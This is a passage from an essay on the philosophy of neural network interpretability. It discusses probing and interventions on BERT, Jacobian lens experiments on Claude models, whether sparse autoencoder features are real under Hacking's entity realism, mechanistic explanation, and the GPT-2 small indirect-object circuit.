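|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
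| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of what it detected. With only six properties, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can succeed on information that this part of the network does not need.

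The fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it first appears. Activations in this layer have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. The evidence that BERT uses broad parts of speech is better, since removing them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5.

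The results also depended on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for random removal. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original method, and its results differed in detail but supported the same overall account. It also proposed two newer removal methods that should remove less unrelated information.

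### Changing where a clause ends

Removing a property shows whether the output gets worse, but changing the property's value allows a more specific prediction. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on sentences such as "The skater that the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT instead encoded the verb as inside the clause, and used this information as English grammar requires, it should tend to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

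The researchers first had to find the directions that encode whether a word is inside a relative clause. They trained probes on pairs of sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the word. All the verbs were in the past tense, where forms such as "liked" are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the probes were unlikely to detect verb agreement instead of clause boundaries.

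Iterative nullspace projection gave them eight directions. They reversed the sign of the activation's component along each direction wherever it indicated the wrong side of the boundary, instead of deleting the component. In the layer with two neurons, this kind of reversal turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). They also made the components four times as large, which would put the point at (−0.5, 3.5), well beyond the recorded plural points. Such a strong change might have unnatural effects, but they report similar trends at other strengths.

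They measured error as the probability BERT gave to the wrong verb, divided by its total probability for "is" and "are". They predicted that encoding the verb as inside the relative clause would raise this error and encoding it as outside would lower it. Neither change should affect the error if both nouns had the same number, or if the sentence had no relative clause. If BERT encodes relative clauses as a general category, directions learned from one type of relative clause should also work on others.

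In the standard version of BERT, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Encoding it as outside lowered the error by at most 2 points, which was within the uncertainty of the measurements. The error was only 8 per cent to begin with, so it had little room to fall. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points. The sentences that should not have changed showed no significant change, and random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions from other types of relative clause also worked, but less strongly.

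This is good evidence for two of Harding's conditions, *information* and *use*. Probes found information about clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers had the predicted effects, which supports use in those layers. This is stronger evidence of use than a general decline in BERT's performance would be, because the researchers had predicted which sentences would change and in which direction.

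The 16-point improvement from moving the state towards the truth suggests *misrepresentation* but does not establish it, because the procedure also strengthened activations that were already on the correct side of the boundary. BERT might have encoded some of these verbs correctly but too weakly to outweigh the influence of the nearby noun. To show that BERT had placed the verbs inside the clause, a researcher would also need to check what the probes indicated before the change.

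### Concepts that a model uses without writing them

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched larger models from Anthropic's Claude family for internal states that a model can put into words but often does not. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns each token in a model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. It uses gradients to estimate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later. It averages these estimates over 1,000 texts, so the direction reflects a general tendency to produce the token rather than the token's role in one prompt.

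Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the answer became "6". In 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

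The exchange might change the answer directly if the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction. To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. They also tested whether many operations could use the same state. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, these exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected only a weak trace of the original concept.

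The model could also carry a concept without using it for the task. After reading a Spanish passage, it correctly named the language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so for continuing the passage, this state was more like the ripples in the pond. The model must also have encoded the language somewhere else, since it could still write in Spanish.

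Another experiment separated the information an activation contains from the information the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, subtracted the average for all the concepts, and split the resulting direction into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the lens part at its original value. The researchers chose lens directions for their effect on the output, so some effect was expected. But they chose the "spider" direction for its effect on the word "spider", which does not guarantee that it will help the model count legs.

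These results meet Harding's condition of use, and the averaged activations also provide evidence of information. The results show that misrepresentation is possible, since after the exchange the model's state represents the animal as an ant although the prompt describes a spider, and the answer is wrong in the way we would expect. However, the researchers introduced this error themselves, whereas Harding's test starts from a mistake that the model makes on its own. Researchers could use the same technique for that test by finding a question the model gets wrong, putting in the concept it should have used, and seeing whether the answer improves.

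### Does the interpreter supply the content?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the network represents anything. The network turns numbers into other numbers, a complete description of the calculation need not mention spiders, and the label "spider" comes from a researcher. The philosopher Frances Egan holds roughly this view of computational theories of the mind. She holds that such a theory explains by specifying what a system computes, and that talk about the content of the system's states is a gloss that helps us relate the computation to what we wanted explained. Harding also allows that explanations in terms of representations may turn out to be entirely misleading.

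The sceptic can point out that several labels often fit the same evidence. The "spider" direction might represent spiders, animals that spin webs, or the English word "spider". Experiments can rule out some alternatives. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", they swapped the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The answer changed to the Chinese word for "long", so these directions do more than prepare the model to produce English words. But if two properties always occur together in training, there may be no fact about which one a state represents, as Harding accepts. The theories of content also disagree about such cases. On Millikan's account, the frog's neuron represents food, while someone who stresses what the neuron can detect might say it represents small, dark, moving things.

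Still, the interpreter cannot choose just any label. Someone who labels a direction "France" can predict that exchanging it for "China" will change the capital, the language and the continent together, which the label "Tuesday" would give no reason to expect. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues' interpretation predicted which sentences would change and which would stay the same. The labels are not arbitrary just because the arithmetic is complete without them. A complete description of a gas's molecules can also leave out temperature, and temperature is not arbitrary.

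Egan could reply that a gloss can guide good predictions without being a further fact about the system. The remaining disagreement is philosophical. Dretske, Millikan and Shea think, in their different ways, that a state's history and its role in the system give it content, whereas Egan thinks these facts only make it useful to describe the state as having content. A researcher can explain many of BERT's agreement errors without settling this, as long as her explanation doesn't depend on a distinction her experiments can't make. For instance, if they can't show whether a state represents "spider" or "animal that spins webs", she should not explain a mistake by claiming that the model represented one and not the other.

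## Whether manipulating a feature shows that it is real

People who argue about whether a direction represents "spider" or "animal that spins webs" assume that the direction is a real part of the model rather than just one of many ways to divide up its activations. Researchers often defend this assumption by pointing out that changing a feature changes the model's output. Ian Hacking defended belief in electrons in a similar way.

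### Hacking's argument from electrons

Hacking describes an experiment at Stanford in which physicists looked for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge by measuring the charge on a small superconducting ball. They changed the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that electrons and positrons are real if physicists can spray them.

His more detailed example is an electron gun called PEGGY II. Physicists used it in the 1970s to study weak neutral currents, the interaction that others had found in bubble-chamber photographs. They shone laser light on a crystal to release electrons that mostly spun the same way, fired them at deuterium, and found that slightly more scattered with one spin direction than with the other. They were using the spin of electrons to learn about something else, not testing whether electrons exist.

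We can set out the argument like this:

1. Physicists build devices that use the causal powers of electrons to produce effects in other things.
2. These devices work reliably, and they keep working when theories of the electron change.
3. People who can reliably use a thing's causal powers in this way have good reason to believe that it exists.
4. So physicists have good reason to believe in electrons, even if no current theory of them is true.

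Philosophers call this position *entity realism*. It relies on the difference between using a thing and testing for it. On Hacking's view, someone can experiment on a supposed particle for years without being committed to its existence, but someone who builds a gun that fires the particle is committed to it.

Critics such as David Resnik objected that manipulation already relies on theory, since nobody can see that the gun emits electrons and not something else. Hacking answers that the builders need only a few modest claims, for example that electrons have a certain charge and spin, and that people on the same team can disagree about everything else. This seems right about the gun, but it means that an entity realist has to believe some theoretical claims about an entity as well as believing that it exists.

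Another objection is that nobody can use a black hole to do anything, yet astronomers have good evidence for black holes. Hacking admitted to some scepticism about them, which Dudley Shapere criticized. The argument above does not require this scepticism, because premise 3 allows for good reasons for belief other than use.

People can also misdescribe what they manipulate. Joseph Priestley prepared a gas that he called dephlogisticated air, and showed that a mouse lived longer in it than in ordinary air. The gas was oxygen. His success was a good reason to believe in a gas with these effects, but not in phlogiston. Axel Gelfert raised a harder case in 2003. Engineers design transistors around "holes" that move through a semiconductor and carry positive charge, but a hole is only a place where an electron is missing, and its movement is a pattern in what many electrons do. An entity realist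 can reply that the pattern is real even if it isn't an extra particle. However, the engineers' success doesn't show whether a hole is a particle or a pattern.

### The case for features

In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified that feature. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that Claude would then talk only about the bridge, and even identified itself as the bridge. Someone who knew only the feature's label could have predicted what Claude would talk about, though perhaps not that it would identify itself as the bridge.

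By Hacking's standard, this is closer to testing for a feature than to using one, because the researchers changed the feature to find out what it did. Other experiments use features for another purpose, as the electron gun uses electrons. For example, researchers switch off a few features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation, or to remove a model's knowledge of one subject while leaving the rest intact.

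Grindrod points out that steering usually has to push a feature beyond its normal strength to have a noticeable effect, and that doing so often makes the model produce nonsense. He still thinks the cases where steering works suggest that features play a causal role.

But while an electron might not have existed, any list of numbers of the right length defines a direction in a model's activation space, and adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will change the output somehow. A realist about features therefore has to claim that the model's own computation uses the direction as a unit, not just that the direction exists.

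Some researchers use "real" in a weaker sense. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 features of a small Pythia model for a statistical association with whether film reviews were favourable. He selected 129, using a method meant to keep false discoveries to about 10 per cent. This guards against chance findings like those in the dead salmon study. But the test involves no intervention, and a feature that failed it might still play a part in something other than sentiment.

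Steering would support the realist's stronger claim if it worked well only with the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it does. They trained sparse autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activations and compared their dictionaries. In one set for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features from the smallest training run closely matched features from the largest. Of the features from the run with 50 million activations, 29 per cent did.

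They also tested the features as tools. In one test, they switched off the features associated with one class of texts to see whether this affected a classifier's judgments about only that class. The scores hardly depended on the amount of training data. In other intervention tests, more data sometimes improved the results and sometimes worsened them. Two dictionaries can therefore be about equally good for some purposes even though nearly all their features differ. This is like two teams building equally good guns, one that fires electrons and one that fires a particle missing from the first team's physics.

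### Different dictionaries for the same model

A realist might hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They compared features by cosine similarity, and for GPT-2 they counted a feature in a larger dictionary as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7.

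Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally made its reconstructions more accurate, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

A larger dictionary can add missing features, but it can also replace existing features with combinations of them. Suppose that a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". One with nine features can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only one to describe the blue square. Training rewards using fewer features at once, so it can favour "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

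To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in a dictionary. It approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they may not fully describe many of the features.

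This does not seem to refute realism. Someone who believes in dogs can also believe in greyhounds, and there may be no single correct level of detail. It is harder to explain why dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. The two dictionaries shared 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of about 33,000 for Pythia 160M. Some of the unshared features had labels that predicted their activity well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A good label therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

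Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, 52.2 per cent of a dictionary's features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and 9.8 per cent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With longer training, about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

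These percentages depend on the autoencoder's design as well as on GPT-2. With an older design, 81 per cent of features were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but the reconstructions captured about 83 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 89. A researcher can therefore get more stable features by accepting less accurate reconstructions.

### Believing in subspaces instead

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features come from different ways of describing the same region of activation space. Suppose that some of what a network encodes lies in a plane. One dictionary has features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can represent any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two features. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, both dictionaries are equally accurate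 and sparse. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the dictionaries share no features.

Steering can't decide between them. A researcher who has only the first dictionary can add its features at 0 and 120 degrees in equal amounts:

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

The result is exactly the second dictionary's feature at 60 degrees. A researcher can make the same changes with either dictionary. The experiments would show the effects of changes within the plane, but not that either set of features contains the network's units.

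Gerasimov and colleagues checked this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and gave the other 80 unrelated directions. Those 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, whereas the features in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. More data would not necessarily fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on ever more data will come to agree under certain conditions, but one of these is that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, and the best dictionaries contain different features in the plane.

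The unstable features in GPT-2 also covered similar subspaces from one seed to the next. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the subspaces are much larger than a plane. Their effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions in a layer with 768, and any two 450-dimensional subspaces of such a layer must share at least 132 dimensions. The similarity may therefore be only weak evidence that a realist should believe in the subspaces and not in single features. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in real models arises in this way.

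Hacking's argument also gives little support to these particular subspaces, because the unstable features had little effect on the model. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, but this still harmed the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones did.

So a realist would be wrong to reject all individual features. She has much better reason to believe in those that keep reappearing and have the predicted effects at ordinary strengths. If only a subspace reappears, and changes within it have predictable effects, she can believe in the subspace and treat the features as a convenient way to describe it.

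Even so, a feature's reappearance in 96 dictionaries is weaker evidence than Richard Skaer had for the dense bodies, which he trusted because two very different microscopes showed them. The 96 dictionaries came from one method and one set of data, so if training favours a "blue square" feature, it may do so in every run. But features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 were mostly unstable, so stability reflects something that the trained GPT-2 learned, even if the features are not its units.

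### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and then check whether any were dangerous. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that this plan assumes what he called the *strong feature hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each of which stands for one concept people can understand. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but finding many such directions does not show that a network's computation involves nothing else.

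His example is a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The count has a definite role, but someone who looked only at which inputs made it rise might never work out what it was. A network could have internal states like this, and researchers who label features by the texts that activate them could easily misread such states.

Smith also borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a system can know something without having any internal state that represents it. A chess program may choose a move because it searched a huge number of continuations and this move did best on average. Its preference results from the whole search, and there may be no separate state that represents the reason. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a list of its features might not include the goal.

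These arguments show that even a thousand successful steering experiments would not establish that a dictionary is complete, though they do not make the Golden Gate Bridge feature any less real. Continuing to enlarge the dictionary would not help much either. In the extreme case, it could have one feature for every recorded activation, which would reproduce the records perfectly without explaining them.

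### Holism about features

Grindrod asks whether features are the basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words. If so, the vector for "king" might combine features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. He prefers a form of holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, and the model captures these relations by placing words with similar meanings close together.

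Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features can add up to a model's activations without being parts of meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on a separate sheet and cuts each sheet into ten strips. The same strip could help rebuild many different words, but it would not be part of their meanings.

Grindrod's examples support his view. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one small dictionary gives a strongly active feature for forms of "grow" and weaker ones for "-ing" endings, first-person contexts and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature contains most of the word's meaning, so the others do not look like components of that meaning. Grindrod concludes that features are on a par with words and belong in the same network of similarities.

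This requires features to be separate, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. He may be right about those two, but our intuitions about meaning are weak evidence of how a model's activations divide into features. Leask and colleagues found features in larger dictionaries that were close to several features in a smaller one, so some features do sometimes lie between others. Grindrod sets their conclusion aside because he thinks it rests on only two dictionaries, but they studied ten dictionaries from two models.

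Holism is compatible with entity realism, since a feature could have real effects even if its meaning depends on its neighbours. But if its meaning does depend on them, the same direction might need a different label in a dictionary where its neighbours are different.

### Using features without believing in them

Constructive empiricists, such as Bas van Fraassen, believe only what a theory says about observable things, so they could avoid most of this dispute. They could say "the bridge feature is active", amplify the feature and rely on the result, while remaining agnostic about whether the model contains any such unit. They would only need the dictionary to be right about what people can observe, such as the model's output text. Two dictionaries with different features could both meet this standard, and constructive empiricists would not have to choose between them.

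Many researchers already work somewhat like this. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. But their reasons differ from van Fraassen's. They doubt that features are the model's units, because different dictionaries contain different features, and they would presumably doubt it less if every run produced the same ones. Van Fraassen would remain agnostic even then, because nobody can perceive a direction in activation space.

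His position is also more demanding than it may seem, because an empirically adequate dictionary has to be right about every observable output, including the model's answers to prompts that nobody has tried. Making a model talk about a bridge doesn't require such a dictionary. But someone who declares a model safe because she searched a dictionary for signs of deception and found none does need that dictionary to be empirically adequate, whether or not she believes that features are real.

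## Explaining a network by its parts and their organisation

Even if a researcher had a dictionary of every feature in a language model, and all of the features were real, she would still not know how the model completes a sentence, just as someone with a list of a clock's wheels and springs does not know how the clock keeps time. She would also need to know what each part does and how the parts fit together. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, think that scientists often explain things by finding this out.

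### Entities and activities

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells must be close enough for the molecules to cross.

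If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. If a scientist can't say what that activity is, her explanation has a gap. A part's *function* is the role it plays in the mechanism. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood.

Machamer and colleagues agree with Woodward that explanations do not need laws. No law describes how proteins bind to DNA, but biologists can still say how a protein would differ if one base in the DNA were different. However, they require more of an explanation than Woodward does. An equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser can meet his conditions even if it leaves out roots and cells. A mechanist would also want to know what the roots do with the water.

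Mechanists also explain how a system came to be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two questions about memory: how children develop the ability to recall events, and how people store memories of them. Answering the first means describing earlier causes, such as the growth of the hippocampus (a part of the brain) and conversations with parents, while answering the second means describing parts that are working now. Explaining a network's training differs in the same way from explaining how the trained network works.

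### Which parts belong to a mechanism

Blood flow in the brain increases when people think, but this does not show that blood flow explains thinking. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, called *mutual manipulability*, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour of a whole system. A scientist has good reason to include the part if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs memory, and asking someone to memorise a route changes activity in the hippocampus.

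In the two-channel network, where *y* = 2*h*₁, changing the input changes both neurons, but only *h*₁ affects the output. So only *h*₁ passes Craver's test.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second half of the test is incoherent. Suppose a conductor's gesture makes a choir sing louder. The choir's singing consists of the singers' singing, so the gesture cannot make the singers louder by making the choir louder. It has to affect at least some of the singers directly. But Woodward's third condition allows an intervention on one thing to affect another only through the first. So nobody can intervene, in Woodward's sense, on a whole to see how its parts respond.

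Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini offered a different test. If scientists keep failing to change the whole without also directly changing certain parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of those parts. Beate Krickel defended Craver's test by suggesting that scientists intervene on an earlier stage of the whole's behaviour, and that this stage then causes later activity in the parts. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that the experiments show whether a part lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. On this view, the conductor's gesture is an input, so its direct effect on the singers is not a problem.

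This last reply works well for networks. A researcher who "changes the whole" normally changes the prompt, which comes before the activations in the causal order. But the test still has the problems of single ablations, so a researcher who tests redundant neurons one at a time would leave them all out of the mechanism. A language model also probably has a great many components between the prompt and the answer, most with tiny effects.

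### Borrowing methods from biology

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They say that most of explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a separate method for each user's question. This strategy can show which inputs affected a decision, but not how the system works as a whole.

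One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label marked "phone" on an apple can make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Researchers who examined CLIP's inner layers found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases, whereas a map that highlights the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

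Kästner and Crook recommend combining several activities and repeating them as hypotheses improve. Chris Olah and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back to the input. They concluded that neurons that detect simple stripes feed neurons that detect lines, which feed neurons that detect curves. To check whether the "curve" neurons were only responding to a few familiar curved objects, they tested them with artificial curves and found that neither the colour of a curve nor whether it was filled in mattered. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did.

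Kästner and Crook call this last step a *severe test*, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That may be slightly generous, because a different algorithm could also produce similar responses. The hand-built network is better evidence when combined with the tracing of connections in the original. The curve detectors are also a small part of InceptionV1, while Kästner and Crook want explanations of whole systems. They admit that this would take much more time and money than the usual methods, and think it may be worthwhile only where mistakes would be serious. But they point out that researchers can perform almost any experiment on a network, which neuroscientists cannot do on a brain.

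Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, names three stages of such research. *Decomposition* divides an ability into simpler operations, *localisation* finds the parts that carry them out, and *recomposition* combines the findings into a working model, like the hand-built network. Rabiza also discusses a sparse autoencoder that turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easier to interpret. This is at most a decomposition, since it does not show how the features work together.

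Strict mechanists could object that a network is not a mechanism. They think a complete mechanistic explanation must include the physical details, but a network usually runs as a series of matrix multiplications, with no physical object for each neuron. Rabiza replies that a description of a network can be a *mechanism sketch*, which leaves those details out on purpose. This dispute may not matter much, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism.

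### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how. A simple rule would give the right answer: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that seems to do roughly this:

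1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and output its position. *Induction heads* output similar information by a longer route, with help from *previous token heads*.
2. At "to", the last word, four *S-inhibition heads* ("S" stands for "subject") collect this information from the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, so that these put less weight on "John".
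3. Also at "to", three *name mover heads* attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains two *negative name mover heads*, which make the name they attend to less likely, and eight *backup name mover heads*. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they disabled all three name mover heads and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent.

To find which heads affected which others, they worked backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. They then tested what particular heads contributed. For example, step 1 might pass on either the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. When they patched in outputs that carried the wrong position, the model's score fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed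 the name but kept the position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. So this step mostly passes on information about position.

To see how much the circuit could do by itself, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 in the full model and by 3.10 in the circuit:

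3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87

The circuit therefore recovered 87 per cent of the behaviour, at least by this measure. Its attention heads did this with the MLP blocks left intact. When the researchers disabled all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task.

A score of 87 per cent also doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads reproduced the model's score about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random and when whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the circuit's original score.

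They guessed that the backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, though the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and showed similar compensation. The guess is about how the heads arose, so it could be wrong without affecting the account of what they do now.

### Does the explanation carry over to other sentences?

The rule of crossing out repeated names should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead caused no such problem. Knowing the circuit therefore helped them find a real weakness, although they admit that someone could have found it without that knowledge.

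But the model still preferred the right name in most cases, which the rule does not explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuit with the full model on sentences of this kind. Each score below is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one.

| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit / model |
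|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition can respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Isolating the circuit replaces the routes from every word except the second "John" with averages, so only "John" can trigger these heads, and the isolation itself marks "John" as the name to avoid.

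They searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems right for the parts but less so for the explanation, since the three-step rule does not cover sentences in which both names repeat.

Shared parts are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they may seem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants in which each variant's own circuit worked better on its prompts than the other variant's circuit did. Yet the two circuits in each pair shared 30 to 48 per cent of their combined connections, compared with about 3 per cent for random circuits. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) broadly confirmed the circuit using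 features instead of heads, but found that the mechanism differed slightly when the order of the names changed from "Mary and John" to "John and Mary".

The circuit is worst at explaining the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that it gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Mistakes are so rare on this task that they barely affect an average score. Many are also close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, but the circuit still matched the model less often on mistakes than on equally close correct answers.

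They then restored 63 of the omitted contributions, each from one head at one position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, restoring heads outside the circuit changed what the S-inhibition and name mover heads attended to, and the circuit output "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model had. The 26 heads therefore explain a lot about why GPT-2 small usually outputs "Mary", but explaining why it sometimes outputs "John" requires other parts of the model.

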